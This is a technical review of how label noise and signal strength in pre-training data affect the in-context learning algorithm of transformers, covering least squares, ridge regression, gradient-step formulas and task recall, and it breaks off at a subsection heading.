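# How label noise and weak signal in pre-training data affect the algorithm a transformer learns

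## What is an in-context algorithm, and where can noise enter its training?

A transformer is the type of neural network used in today's large language models. A trained transformer can often solve a task it wasn't trained on if its prompt contains a few worked examples. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it happens without any change to the model's weights. To study it under controlled conditions, they train small transformers from scratch on many artificial learning problems, a stage called pre-training, and then try to work out what procedure the trained model applies to a new problem.

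Much of the theory assumes correct labels and classes that lie far apart. Frei and Vardi (2024), in *Trained Transformer Classifiers Generalize and Exhibit Benign Overfitting In-Context*, proved guarantees for a simple transformer pre-trained on such data, but left open whether harder or noisier pre-training data would lead to "a qualitatively different algorithm". They expected the theory to look very different in that case, because their method of proof gives no guarantee for a model that has memorised wrong labels. To answer the question, we first need to define what "algorithm" means for a trained network and specify which part of the training data is noisy.

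### A forward pass as a learning algorithm

A learning algorithm takes a set of labelled examples and returns predictions for new inputs. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) points out that ordinary least squares is also an in-context learner by this description. A statistician chooses least squares, whereas a transformer's procedure is whatever pre-training over many prompts produces. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, distinguishes pre-training, which changes the model's weights, from later adaptation to a prompt, which changes only its internal activations.

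Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, set the pattern for the experiments. For each pre-training task, they drew a random weight vector w in d = 20 dimensions, drew random inputs, and computed the labels yᵢ = w·xᵢ. The prompt was a list of pairs, x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, followed by a query input whose label the model had to predict. Training used about 32 million tasks, each with a new weight vector. They then tested the 12-layer model on unseen weight vectors, with squared error scaled so that always answering zero scores 1. The error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Looking up the closest weight vector from training cannot explain this, because even the best match among the 32 million would leave an error of about 0.2.

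So the model computes something from the examples. Two textbook procedures serve as the usual candidates.

Least squares picks the weight vector w that minimises the sum of squared gaps between the predictions w·xᵢ and the labels yᵢ. With fewer examples than dimensions many vectors fit perfectly, and the convention is to take the shortest. Ridge regression adds a penalty λ‖w‖² on large weights. If the rows of X are the context inputs and y is the list of labels, the ridge solution is

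w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy,

and λ = 0 gives back least squares, as long as the inverse exists. Suppose the true weights are Gaussian with variance τ² and the labels carry Gaussian noise with variance σ². Ridge regression with λ = σ²/τ² is then the Bayes-optimal rule, meaning the prediction rule with the lowest possible average error for that distribution of tasks. Akram and Vikalo (2024), in *Transformers as Implicit State Estimators*, add that this penalty gives the best rule among those linear in the labels even without the Gaussian assumption.

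Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, compared trained transformers with these candidates. They proved by construction that a transformer can carry out a gradient step or an exact ridge update, then tested what trained models do. On noise-free problems in eight dimensions, a 16-layer model agreed with least squares to within a squared difference of 0.01. With fewer than eight examples, infinitely many weight vectors fit the data, and the model's predictions still matched those of the shortest one. The algorithm a model matched best depended on its depth. One-layer models came closest to a single gradient step (though not very close), models with two to four layers to ridge regression, and models with eight or more to least squares.

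A transformer whose predictions match those of least squares may not be running least squares. Least squares recovers a noiseless linear rule at any input scale, yet when Garg and colleagues tripled the scale of the inputs in the prompt, their model's error at 40 examples rose to 0.58. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites further experiments in which models trained for in-context least squares fail when the distribution of prompts shifts, with errors that reflect the structure of the training distribution. "The transformer runs least squares" is therefore best read as a description of its behaviour on prompts like those in training. This caution does not apply to the one-layer model below, because its formula is exact.

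### The one-layer formula

Attention is the operation that moves information between positions in a prompt. The layer scores each position against the others, uses the softmax function to turn the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes a weighted average. Linear attention leaves out the softmax, which makes the layer simple enough for exact analysis.

Frei and Vardi arrange a prompt with N context examples as a matrix E with N + 1 columns. Each of the first N columns stacks an input xᵢ on top of its label yᵢ. The last column stacks the query input x on top of a zero, since its label is missing. For that last column, linear attention computes the product

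(value matrix) · (1/N) E Eᵀ · (key–query matrix) · (last column),

and the bottom entry of the result is the prediction. Frei and Vardi then simplify the two weight matrices. They let the value matrix read only the label row of E, and let the key–query matrix act only on the inputs, through a single d × d matrix W. The label row is (y₁, …, y_N, 0). Multiplying it by Eᵀ adds up the context columns, each weighted by its own label, and the query drops out of the sum because of its zero. What remains is

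ŷ = (average of yᵢxᵢ) · W x.

For classification the labels are +1 and −1, and the sign of ŷ is the predicted class. Pre-training can change only W.

The formula is also one step of gradient descent. For a linear rule w·x whose loss is half the mean squared error on the context examples, the gradient at w = 0 is minus the average of yᵢxᵢ, so a step of size η from zero gives w = η × (average of yᵢxᵢ). The resulting prediction for the query is the formula above with W equal to η times the identity matrix. The logistic loss, common in classification, gives a step in the same direction. A general W is a gradient step with a learned preconditioner, a matrix that stretches some directions and shrinks others. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, gave this construction for linear attention and found that trained layers matched it, with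 a step size tuned to the family of tasks. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a single layer of linear attention can do no better than one such step.

A small case with two context points in two dimensions:

- The first point is x₁ = (1, 3) with label +1, so y₁x₁ = (1, 3).
- The second is x₂ = (−3, 1) with label −1, so y₂x₂ = (3, −1).
- The average is (2, 1).
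- The query is x = (1, −3).

If W is the identity, ŷ = 2·1 + 1·(−3) = −1, so the model answers −1. Now suppose the second coordinate had four times the variance of the first across the pre-training tasks, and pre-training produced a W that shrinks it by a factor of four. Then W x = (1, −0.75) and ŷ = 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so the model answers +1. The examples are the same in both cases, so the change in the answer comes entirely from the W learned in pre-training. However, W is the same for every prompt, so it can only reflect what is typical of the pre-training tasks, whereas ridge regression inverts a matrix built from the current prompt.

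### Where noise can enter

Each of Frei and Vardi's classification tasks has a centre μ in a random direction at distance R from the origin. Each label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input is x = yμ + z, where z is Gaussian spread, so the two classes are centred at μ and −μ. Multiplying an input by its label gives yx = μ + yz. Averaging yx over many examples therefore estimates μ, because the μ terms reinforce each other while the spread partly cancels. If z has unit variance in each of its d coordinates, the average over N clean examples is μ plus an error of length about √(d/N).

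**Context labels.** Suppose each label in the prompt is flipped with probability p < 1/2. If a fraction q of the labels ends up wrong, the average becomes (1 − 2q)μ plus an error of the same size as before. One wrong label in five reduces the signal to 60% of its strength without changing its direction. The signal reverses only when more than half the labels are wrong. Very short prompts are fragile because a few wrong labels can make up a majority. In the worked case, flipping the label of x₂ changes the average to (−1, 2) and the prediction from 1.25 to −2.5.

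**Query labels.** A wrong query label leaves the forward pass untouched and corrupts the training target. Each training step moves W by some positive multiple of

(query label) × (average of yᵢxᵢ) xᵀ,

so a flipped query label pushes W in exactly the opposite direction. How much harm this does depends on whether tasks repeat. With squared error and a fresh task at every step, zero-mean noise in the query label adds a constant to the expected loss and leaves the best weights where they were. With a fixed set of B pre-training tasks, gradient descent can fit an individual wrong label in the weights. That is what memorising a pre-training label means here, and it differs from repeating a wrong label that stands in the prompt.

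Training data are separable if some setting of the weights classifies every case correctly. In the one-layer model, this means that a single W makes the query label times ŷ positive in all B tasks. These conditions are B linear inequalities in the d² entries of W, and flipping a query label reverses one of them. If two tasks have nearly the same context average and query but opposite query labels, no W of reasonable size satisfies both inequalities by a clear margin.

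Noise can enter through the inputs even when every label is correct. If R is small relative to the spread, the problem is still hard because the spread obscures the signal in both the context average and the query. Even a classifier that used the exact μ would get about 16% of queries wrong at R = 1 with unit variance, because that share of points falls on the wrong side of the boundary. That classifier can't distinguish these points from mislabelled ones.

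Noise that appears only in test prompts cannot alter the algorithm, because the weights are already fixed, but it can reveal which algorithm the model learned. When Garg and colleagues added label noise to the test prompts of their cleanly trained model, its error followed that of least squares, including the peak when the number of examples is near the input dimension d. Ridge regression would have done better, but they note that clean training did not favor learning it. Frei and Vardi also flip labels only at test time, so their theorems cover how a cleanly trained model handles noise but not what noisy training would have produced.

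In *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers*, Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng (2026) trained the one-layer model with noise in different places. With 20 context examples in 500 dimensions and 20% of the context labels flipped, accuracy on new clean queries still reached 1.0. When they flipped 40%, accuracy on the training queries never reached 1.0. The averaging argument predicts this, because at that rate more than half of the 20 labels are wrong in about one prompt in eight.

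They also ran the model with both context and query labels flipped, in 1,500 dimensions. At p = 0.2 and R near 9, accuracy reached 0.8, the maximum possible when a fifth of the query labels are wrong. Cutting R to 1.35 reduced accuracy to chance, and raising p to 0.3 at the larger R gave 0.63 against a ceiling of 0.7. These results suggest that signal strength matters, but the study is small. It also doesn't isolate the effect of noisy query labels, because its two sets of runs differ in dimension and signal strength as well as in which labels are flipped.

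### Three possible outcomes

Noisy pre-training could change a constant in the rule a transformer learns while leaving the rule itself the same. In the standard case, ridge regression, Akyürek and colleagues found that the penalty λ that best describes their models rises with the noise in the training labels, while the formula stays the same. Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics*, report something similar for classification with softmax attention, where they argue that it is misleading to describe the algorithm as gradient descent. In the rule they extracted, each layer moves the context points and their labels toward others with similar features and labels, and the query moves toward one of the resulting clusters. They recovered the same rule when they retrained with 30% of labels flipped. Some of that agreement probably comes from their method, which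 forces every layer to treat all feature coordinates alike and all classes alike, so the weights can take few other forms.

A second possibility is that the model learns a new procedure, which no choice of constants in the old rule can reproduce. For example, it might estimate the label noise from the prompt and weight the labels accordingly, or give less weight to examples that are inconsistent with the rest. Switching from ridge regression to least squares only changes a constant, since it sets λ to zero, whereas switching from one gradient step to ridge regression changes the procedure, because ridge regression uses the covariance of the inputs in each prompt.

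The model might also recall stored training tasks, answering from the ones that best fit the prompt. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) documents this for regression when there are few distinct pre-training tasks. With up to about 64 tasks, the model performed optimally on those tasks but could not solve new ones. With far more tasks, it could solve new ones, and in the smaller models this change came at roughly 2,900 tasks. Testing on new tasks therefore reveals recall. To tell a changed constant from a new procedure, one has to check whether any rule in the old family fits the model, for instance by comparing it with ridge regression at every value of λ.

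Frei and Vardi's one-layer model cannot show all of this. It computes (average of yᵢxᵢ) · W x whatever the pre-training data, so it cannot learn a procedure outside that formula. For this model, "a qualitatively different algorithm" can only mean a different kind of W. At one extreme, W is close to a multiple of the identity, and the model compares the query with the context average. At the other, the entries of W are fitted to chance features of particular training tasks.

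## What does a constant level of noise do to in-context regression?

Linear regression with Gaussian noise is the easiest place to see what noisy pre-training does, because there is an exact formula for the best possible rule at every noise level. Each task has a weight vector w drawn from a standard Gaussian in d dimensions. The inputs x are standard Gaussian too, and the labels are

y = w·x + noise,

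where the noise is Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ². It affects context labels and query labels alike, and σ² is the same in every task. (If it differed between tasks, a good rule would have to estimate it from the prompt, which is a harder problem.) The signal w·x has an average variance of d, so a given σ² means little until one compares it with d. At d = 20, noise with σ = 1 has 5% of the variance of the signal.

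### Why the best rule moves from least squares to ridge regression

After N context examples, Bayes' rule gives w a probability density proportional to

exp(−‖y − Xw‖²/2σ² − ‖w‖²/2).

The first term measures how well w fits the context labels, and the second is the Gaussian prior on w. The density peaks where ‖y − Xw‖² + σ²‖w‖² is smallest, and minimising that sum is ridge regression with penalty λ = σ². The density is Gaussian, so its peak is also its mean, which is the estimate with the lowest expected squared error. As σ² goes to zero, the estimate approaches the least-squares solution with the smallest norm.

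The ridge penalty helps mainly in directions that the prompt barely covers. In a direction where the context inputs have a total squared length of s² (an eigenvalue of XᵀX), least squares estimates the component of w with an error variance of σ²/s². Ridge regression shrinks that estimate by the factor s²/(s² + σ²), which reduces the error to σ²/(s² + σ²). With σ² = 1 and s² = 20, the errors are 0.050 for least squares and 0.048 for ridge regression, so the penalty hardly matters. With s² = 0.1, they are 10 and 0.91, while guessing zero would give 1.

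*The Price of Choosing Examples* (2026) gives the total error on a query x as σ² + xᵀ(I + XᵀX/σ²)⁻¹x when w has unit variance. This formula includes the inputs but not the labels. When the context covers the query's direction well, the avoidable part of the error falls roughly as σ²/N, so if the noise variance quadruples, it takes about four times as many examples to keep that part the same.

At very high noise, the ridge solution is close to the result of a single gradient step from zero. When σ² far exceeds every eigenvalue of XᵀX, the matrix (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ is close to I/σ², so the ridge solution is close to Xᵀy/σ², which is what that step produces. One layer of linear attention performs the same computation.

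### One layer of linear attention: the same rule with a smaller step

*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* shows that the pre-training loss of such a layer equals a constant plus the expected squared distance between the layer's effective weight vector and the ridge solution with penalty σ². Training therefore moves the layer toward ridge regression. The layer can't invert a matrix built from the prompt, so the closest it can get is one gradient step. The paper gives the best step size as a ratio of two expectations, which are easy to compute for Gaussian data.

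Write g for the average of yᵢxᵢ and set W = ηI, so that the layer predicts with the weight vector ηg. Leaving aside the noise in the query label, the expected squared error is

E‖ηg − w‖² = η² E‖g‖² − 2η E[g·w] + d,

which is smallest at η = E[g·w] / E‖g‖².

- For a given w, each yᵢxᵢ averages to w. So E[g·w] = E‖w‖² = d.
- N²‖g‖² is a sum over all pairs of context examples. The N(N − 1) pairs of different examples contribute d each on average.
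- The N pairs of an example with itself contribute E[y²‖x‖²] = d(d + 2) + σ²d each.
- Adding these up and dividing by N² gives E‖g‖² = (d/N)(N + d + 1 + σ²).

The best step size is therefore

η = N / (N + d + 1 + σ²).

Noise appears only in the denominator, next to a term d + 1 that is there even when every label is exact. That term comes from the random inputs. With finitely many examples, the inputs are not perfectly balanced across directions, so the average of yᵢxᵢ differs from w even without label noise. The d + 1 term therefore already makes the best step smaller, and label noise shrinks it a little further.

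The table lists the step size and the expected squared error, excluding noise in the query label, for d = 10 and N = 20. A model that always answers zero would have an error of 10.

| σ | Best step size | Error of one step | Error of ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 3.8 | about 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 5.0 | about 4.0 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 8.5 | about 8.5 |

Between σ = 0 and σ = 3 the step size shrinks by less than a quarter, and using the wrong one adds little error. At σ = 3, a layer with the step size for clean data would have an error of 5.4, against 5.0 with the right one. The gap between one step and ridge regression changes far more. With clean labels, ridge regression recovers w exactly and the single step leaves a third of the error, while at σ = 10 the two have nearly the same error, so heavy noise removes most of the advantage of a more elaborate algorithm.

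Noise leaves the rule exactly the same apart from a smaller step only if the inputs have equal variance in every direction. Suppose direction i has variance vᵢ and the variances sum to V. The same algebra gives the best W a diagonal entry of N/((N + 1)vᵢ + V + σ²) for that direction. With N = 20 and two directions of variance 1 and 4, the entries are 0.77 and 0.22 on clean data, a ratio of 3.4. At σ² = 100 they are 0.16 and 0.11, a ratio of 1.5. Noise therefore shrinks W and also moves it toward a multiple of the identity.

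Whatever the noise level, the layer takes one preconditioned gradient step, because its formula requires it. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* proves that, under mild symmetry conditions, the best layer takes one gradient step on a linear regression loss even when the labels come from a nonlinear function, such as a random neural network. Testing whether noise makes a model switch algorithms requires a model that can represent several.

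### What larger transformers learn from noisy labels

Li, Ildiz and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Algorithms*, trained a 12-layer transformer with the GPT-2 architecture on 32 million random regression tasks with d = 20 and σ = 1. On new tasks, its error matched that of the best ridge regression at every prompt length up to 40, and was lower than that of least squares. They chose the best of five ridge penalties from 0.01 to 1, the largest of which equals σ², the theoretically correct value. This result agrees with the rising penalty that Akyürek and colleagues found.

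Li and colleagues also measured how much a single bad example raises the error. They replaced the first example in a prompt with a new input whose label had the wrong sign. For a model trained without noise, the error rose most when the number of examples was near d. A model trained with label noise was much more stable.

The formulas above explain both results. Least squares multiplies an error in the labels by up to 1/s, where s is the smallest singular value of X. When N = d = 20, s is typically about 0.12, so in the worst case label errors grow about eightfold. In ridge regression the factor is s/(s² + σ²), which is at most 1/(2σ) for any inputs. With σ = 1, changing one label by some amount moves the estimated weight vector by at most half that amount. Least squares is exactly right on clean prompts, so without noise there is no reason to give up accuracy for this protection. Li and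 colleagues suggest that a model trained only on noiseless tasks has in a sense overfitted to the absence of noise. They derive their generalisation bounds by assuming that swapping one of m examples changes the expected loss by at most a constant over m, and label noise makes that assumption more realistic.

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, trained GPT-2 models at five noise levels from σ = 0.2 to σ = 1, again with d = 20, and tested each model at several levels. When the test noise was below about 0.5, the level of training noise made little difference. Above 0.5, models trained with substantial noise did clearly better than models trained with little or none. This fits their separate finding that Gaussian noise in the prompt had little effect on a model's accuracy until σ reached about 0.45.

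It also fits the theory. With 40 examples in 20 dimensions, the eigenvalues of XᵀX run from roughly 3 to 117. A penalty of 0.25, the right one for σ = 0.5, shrinks the estimate by only about 7% in the direction with the smallest eigenvalue and by less in the others, so ridge regression and least squares give almost the same answers. A penalty of 1 would shrink the estimate in that direction by more than 20%.

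Noisy training hurt performance on clean prompts only for the smallest model, which had three layers. Models with six and twelve layers did about as well on clean prompts after noisy training as after clean training. The ridge penalty alone can't explain a notable increase in error on long prompts, because ridge regression tuned for σ = 1 would lose less than 1% of the signal variance on a prompt of 40 clean examples. Cheng and colleagues attribute the small model's worse performance to its limited capacity, which seems right, though they don't show what it computes instead.

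Cheng and colleagues compare their transformers with least squares, nearest neighbours and a simple average of yᵢxᵢ. They describe least squares as the optimal estimator, which is true only without noise. Because they leave out ridge regression, their results show that noisy training helps on noisy prompts, but not that it helps by raising a ridge penalty. They also report that under label noise their transformer kept improving as the number of examples approached d, where the error of least squares rises sharply. In earlier work, the model that Garg and colleagues trained without noise followed least squares through that peak. It isn't obvious why two models of the same architecture should differ on this.

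Later work is less encouraging about robustness to noisy prompts. *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025) added Gaussian noise to only 10 of the 39 context labels, which markedly raised the error on the next query regardless of where the noisy examples appeared in the prompt. Any rule with one fixed penalty has this weakness because it treats corrupted and clean labels the same way.

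In Lutz and colleagues' classification experiments with 30% of labels corrupted, an unconstrained transformer gave the correct class nearly the same probability as one with their symmetry constraint. This is some evidence that the constraint didn't produce the agreement between clean and noisy training, but the two transformers could still be using different procedures to make similar predictions.

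### When training tasks repeat, the model can recall them

So far every training prompt came with a new weight vector. Suppose instead that each pre-training task takes its weight vector from a fixed pool of K vectors and adds new inputs and new noise. The number of pre-training tasks, B, can be much larger than K. A model can now do well in training by working out which vector in the pool produced the prompt. The review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) calls this retrieval-based in-context learning and reserves "true" in-context learning for success on weight vectors outside the pool.

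Raventós and colleagues, in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, compare transformers with the best possible rule for each case. For new weight vectors it is ridge regression with penalty σ². For the pool it is a weighted average of the K stored vectors, in which the vector w⁽ⁱ⁾ has a weight proportional to

exp(−(1/2σ²) Σⱼ (yⱼ − w⁽ⁱ⁾·xⱼ)²).

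A stored vector that fits the context labels closely gets nearly all the weight, and one that fits them badly gets almost none.

Raventós and colleagues' main model had eight layers and was trained on 128 million prompts with d = 8, σ² = 0.25 and up to 16 examples each. As noted earlier, models with small pools learned recall. To find the pool size at which this stops, they doubled and then quadrupled the number of prompts per weight vector. With pools of up to 2¹⁴ (16,384) vectors, the extra data made the model more like the recall rule, as expected, since recall achieves the lowest possible training loss at every pool size. From 2¹⁵ upward, the extra data made the model more like ridge regression, even though its training loss remained above what recall would have achieved.

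Three further results suggest that the change is a real switch between algorithms:

- A model with a pool below the threshold first came closer to ridge regression during training and then moved away again as it learned the pool. In the smaller models, where they followed this in detail, the turning point came later for larger pools, and above the threshold it did not come at all.
- The large-pool models were not simply recalling with blurred memories. With 2¹³ or more vectors, the transformer did better on new tasks than a version of the recall rule in which each stored vector is spread into a Gaussian cloud of the best possible width.
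- Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, lowered the threshold. More layers raised it in the smaller models, as did wider ones, so spare capacity seems to favour recall.

### How noise slows recall

The recall rule depends on σ² in a way that is easy to quantify. Compare the vector w that produced the prompt with a typical rival w′ from the pool. The true vector misses each label by the noise alone, with mean square σ². The rival misses by a further (w − w′)·x, whose mean square is ‖w − w′‖², or about 2d for two independent Gaussian vectors. Dividing the difference by 2σ² gives the average evidence from one example:

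2d / 2σ² = d/σ² nats.

A nat of evidence multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7. Picking one vector out of 16,384 takes about 10 nats. At d = 8 and σ² = 0.25, one example provides 32 nats on average. At σ² = 25, an example provides 0.32 nats, so a full prompt of 16 examples provides about 5, and the recall rule has to spread its weight over many stored vectors.

At low noise, recall takes more examples than the average implies, because on any one input about a fifth of the rivals predict a value within 1 of the true signal, and one example does little to rule them out. In practice, recall needs several examples, but still fewer than the eight that least squares needs to determine w.

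At extreme noise, the rules a model might use give nearly the same estimate, so it is almost meaningless to ask which one it uses. If σ is much larger than √(dN), the weights in the recall rule are nearly equal, and the small differences between them are proportional to each stored vector's inner product with Xᵀy. For a large pool, the weighted average is then close to Xᵀy/σ². Ridge regression and the best single gradient step have the same limit.

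Heavy noise reduces recall's advantage in training loss, so one might expect it to lower the threshold pool size at which a model switches from recall to ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues do not test this. They raise the noise in one set of experiments, but only together with the dimension, to keep the signal-to-noise ratio fixed. The noise variance goes from 0.25 at d = 8 to 1 at d = 32, so d/σ² stays at 32 (their appendix mislabels the standard deviations as variances). The threshold in those runs rose from about 2¹⁴ at d = 8 to 2¹⁵ at d = 16 and 2¹⁶ at d = 32. This increase is an effect of dimension, since the evidence per example was held constant.

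### Exact results for linear attention

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025) come closer to an answer for a simpler model in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*. They study essentially the one-layer formula, with one extra input for the average squared label, and fit it to a fixed set of B prompts. They scale the inputs so that the signal has variance 1, and write ρ for the noise variance, which corresponds to σ²/d above. Their formulas hold as d grows, with N and K growing in proportion to d, and B in proportion to d². These scales are natural because estimating w takes about d examples, learning the distribution of weight vectors takes about d vectors, and W has d² entries to fit. Some steps of the derivation are heuristic, but simulations at d = 100 match the curves.

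Noise enters the theory largely through the quantity q = (1 + ρ)d/N. The best step size derived above tends to 1/(1 + q) in this limit. In the factor 1 + ρ, the 1 comes from the randomness of the inputs and the ρ from the noise in the labels. A short prompt acts much like a noisy one because both make q larger.

Consider first very long prompts and a very large pool. Noise in the context labels then averages out, and only the noise in the query labels remains. With t = B/d², the error on new tasks is

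1 − t + ρ/(1 − t) for t < 1, and ρt/(t − 1) for t > 1.

With clean labels, the error falls steadily to zero as B approaches d² and stays there. With any noise, it goes to infinity at B = d², where the layer has just enough weights to fit every query label exactly. At ρ = 0.01, the error is 0.11 for t = 1.1 and 0.02 for t = 2. At ρ = 0.5, it is 5.5 and 1, while always predicting zero would give an error of 1.5. Least squares has the same instability near N = d, but here it occurs in pre-training, where the "examples" are whole prompts, the unknowns are the entries of W, and the noise that matters is in the query labels. A penalty on the size of W flattens the peak. When B is below d², W fits all the noisy query labels, and whether a model can do that and still generalise is a separate question.

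A limited pool makes the noise worse. For long prompts with K > d and t > 1, the error is

ρ + ρk/((k − 1)(t − 1)), where k = K/d.

The avoidable error is proportional to the noise, ρ. At t = 2, it is 1.1ρ for a pool of 10d vectors and 2ρ for a pool of 2d vectors.

Lu and colleagues measure recall by the gap between the error on new tasks and the error on new prompts from the pool. If prompts are long and pre-training data plentiful, this gap is

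(1 − K/d)(1 + cρ/(1 + ρ)) for K < d, and 0 for K > d,

where c is the ratio of B/d² to N/d. With c = 1 and a pool of d/2 vectors, the gap is 0.505 at ρ = 0.01 and 0.75 at ρ = 1. So noise widens the gap below the threshold but leaves the threshold at K = d. Noise in the context labels has averaged out in this limit, however, so the result does not cover the slowing of recall described above.

Recall is also more limited in this model than in a deep transformer, because a single matrix can't store thousands of vectors and pick out one of them. It can only store which directions the pool occupies. If the weight vectors have variance c′ in some direction and total variance C, the best W has the entry Nc′/((N + 1)c′ + C + σ²) for that direction. A pool of K < d vectors leaves d − K directions with no variance, so W is zero in them and the model loses that part of any new task. This accounts for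 the factor 1 − K/d. The formula also shows that noise makes W depend more on the pool. With N = 20 and C = 10, the entry for a direction with variance 1 is about twice as large as the entry for a direction with variance 0.25 when the data is clean, and 3.5 times as large when σ² = 100.

Lu and colleagues then trained softmax-attention transformers with dimensions from 20 to 80. The error again peaked when B was roughly proportional to d², and the gap between new and old tasks closed at a pool size proportional to d, somewhat below K = d. All of these runs used ρ = 0.01, so they confirm the scaling but not the effect of noise. As the paper points out, the peak at B = d² may matter little for large language models, which rarely see the same data twice. The threshold at K = d is not comparable with the 2¹⁴ threshold of Raventós and colleagues, which marks where extra training data starts to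 favour ridge regression.

Later research has mostly varied the learner or the task structure. *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks In-Context* analyses linear attention when the tasks have low-rank structure. It finds that random fluctuations in a finite pre-training set act as implicit regularisation, so a model can behave as if it had a penalty even when none was added. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares linear attention on fixed nonlinear features with models that learn their features, again with a finite pool. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) returns to the regression tasks of Raventós and colleagues but replaces the transformer with kernel regression, which predicts from similarities to stored training prompts. For new tasks, it still uses ridge regression on the context as the benchmark.

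### Recall and learning can improve together

In the experiments of Raventós and colleagues, a model that got better at new tasks lost some accuracy on the pool of pre-training tasks. *In-Context Benign Overfitting*, presented at ICLR 2026, argues that this trade-off is specific to the standard regression set-up. In practice, larger models tend to improve at both. The paper proves that, in a small linear-regression set-up built around feature selection, larger models can memorise the pre-training tasks more faithfully and also do better on new ones. These models memorise tasks rather than wrong labels, so the result differs from benign overfitting in the usual sense.

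The two abilities need not conflict, because a rule could check whether any stored vector fits the prompt to within the noise, use that vector if so, and otherwise fall back on ridge regression. How well this works depends on σ². In eight dimensions, the closest of 16,384 stored vectors is typically at a distance of about 1 from a new one. When σ² = 0.25, using that stored vector on the new task would leave errors with a variance of about 1.3, compared with 0.25 for a true match, and a prompt of 16 examples is usually enough to detect the difference. When σ² = 25, the two variances are 26 and 25, and 16 examples are too few to distinguish them.

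## What is learned when the noise level varies from task to task?

Suppose each pre-training task has its own noise level σ, shared by all the examples in its prompt. The right ridge penalty is still σ², but the model now has to estimate σ from the prompt, because no fixed penalty is right for every task. Take tasks with σ = 1 and σ = 3, and a direction about which the prompt contains little data, with s² = 3 in the earlier notation. The correct penalties, 1 and 9, give errors of 0.25 and 0.75. Swapping the penalties raises the errors to 0.58 and 1.75.

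When there are K possible noise levels, the Bayes-optimal rule is a weighted average of K ridge solutions, as Bai, Chen and colleagues note in *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023):

w = Σₖ P(σₖ | prompt) · (XᵀX + σₖ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy.

A noise level σₖ gets a high probability if the labels scatter around a linear fit by about σₖ. The model therefore has to estimate how noisy the labels are before it can determine how much weight to give them.

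Ridge regression with a fixed penalty is linear in the context labels, so doubling every label doubles the prediction. The Bayes-optimal rule isn't linear, because the labels also change the probabilities of the different noise levels. The best rule that is linear in the labels is ridge regression with the average of σ² as its penalty (5 in this example), since the expected squared error of such a rule depends on the noise only through its average variance. One test is therefore whether a model has lower expected squared error than this ridge regression. If it does, it must be using evidence about σ from the prompt.

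### Four flows of information in a layer

Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, trained stacks of linear attention layers on tasks of this kind. Their simplest version has diagonal weight matrices that treat all input coordinates alike, which leaves four numbers per layer. If X and y stand for the context inputs and labels as they enter a layer, the layer makes these changes to example i:

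- new xᵢ = xᵢ + ω_xx XᵀX xᵢ + ω_xy yᵢ Xᵀy
- new yᵢ = yᵢ + ω_yx (Xᵀy)·xᵢ + ω_yy ‖y‖² yᵢ

The same equations update the query, whose label entry starts at zero. The prediction is the negative of that entry's value after the last layer.

The layer performs gradient descent through ω_yx. If ω_yx equals −η, each context label becomes yᵢ − η(Xᵀy)·xᵢ, its residual after one gradient step from zero. The query's entry becomes the negative of that step's prediction, and the next layer continues from the residuals.

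The number ω_xx changes each eigenvalue s² of XᵀX to s²(1 + ω_xx s²)², so a suitable negative value brings the eigenvalues closer together by shrinking large ones proportionally more than small ones. If the largest is four times the smallest, the ratio can fall to 2.1 after one layer, then to 1.3, 1.05 and 1.002 after the next three. When all the eigenvalues are nearly equal, a single gradient step solves least squares. A model with only ω_yx and ω_xx runs an algorithm that von Oswald and colleagues earlier named GD++. Vladymyrov and colleagues prove that it can converge as fast as Newton's method. But GD++ is linear in the labels at any depth, because XᵀX does not involve them and Xᵀy is linear in them, and it can never beat ridge regression with the best single penalty.

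The number ω_yy rescales every label by the factor 1 + ω_yy‖y‖². A negative value shrinks the labels more when their total size is large. With N examples and roughly balanced inputs, XᵀX is close to N times the identity, and the ridge solution is close to the least-squares solution multiplied by

N/(N + σ²).

For N = 20, this factor is 0.95 at σ = 1 and 0.69 at σ = 3. It is hard to tell from the raw labels which value applies. In ten dimensions, the average squared label is about 11 at σ = 1 and 19 at σ = 3, but it typically differs from these values by 6 to 8, mainly because the length of w varies across tasks. After a few gradient steps have removed most of the signal, ‖y‖² is mostly noise and is a much better indicator of σ.

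The number ω_xy adjusts the size of the next gradient step. Suppose the first layer uses only ω_xy and the second only ω_yx. The first layer adds ω_xy yᵢ Xᵀy to each context input and leaves the query unchanged, because the query's label entry is zero. When the second layer sums yᵢxᵢ, it gets (1 + ω_xy‖y‖²)Xᵀy. With a negative ω_xy, noisier prompts get a smaller step, which is similar to stopping an iterative fit early on noisy data. Vladymyrov and colleagues drop a term they assume to be small and write the factor as 1 + ω_xy Σrᵢ², where rᵢ is the residual of example i after a least-squares fit. The exact factor also contains the squared fitted values, so in a first layer the step shrinks for a strong signal as well as for noise. The two factors are closer in later layers, where the labels are mostly residuals.

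Both ω_yy and ω_xy can make the prediction nonlinear in the labels, but neither affects it in a one-layer model. They can change the query's prediction only through the query's label entry, which is still zero in the first layer, or through a later gradient step, which a one-layer model doesn't have. Adapting to the noise level therefore takes at least two layers of this kind.

### Two layers and two noise levels

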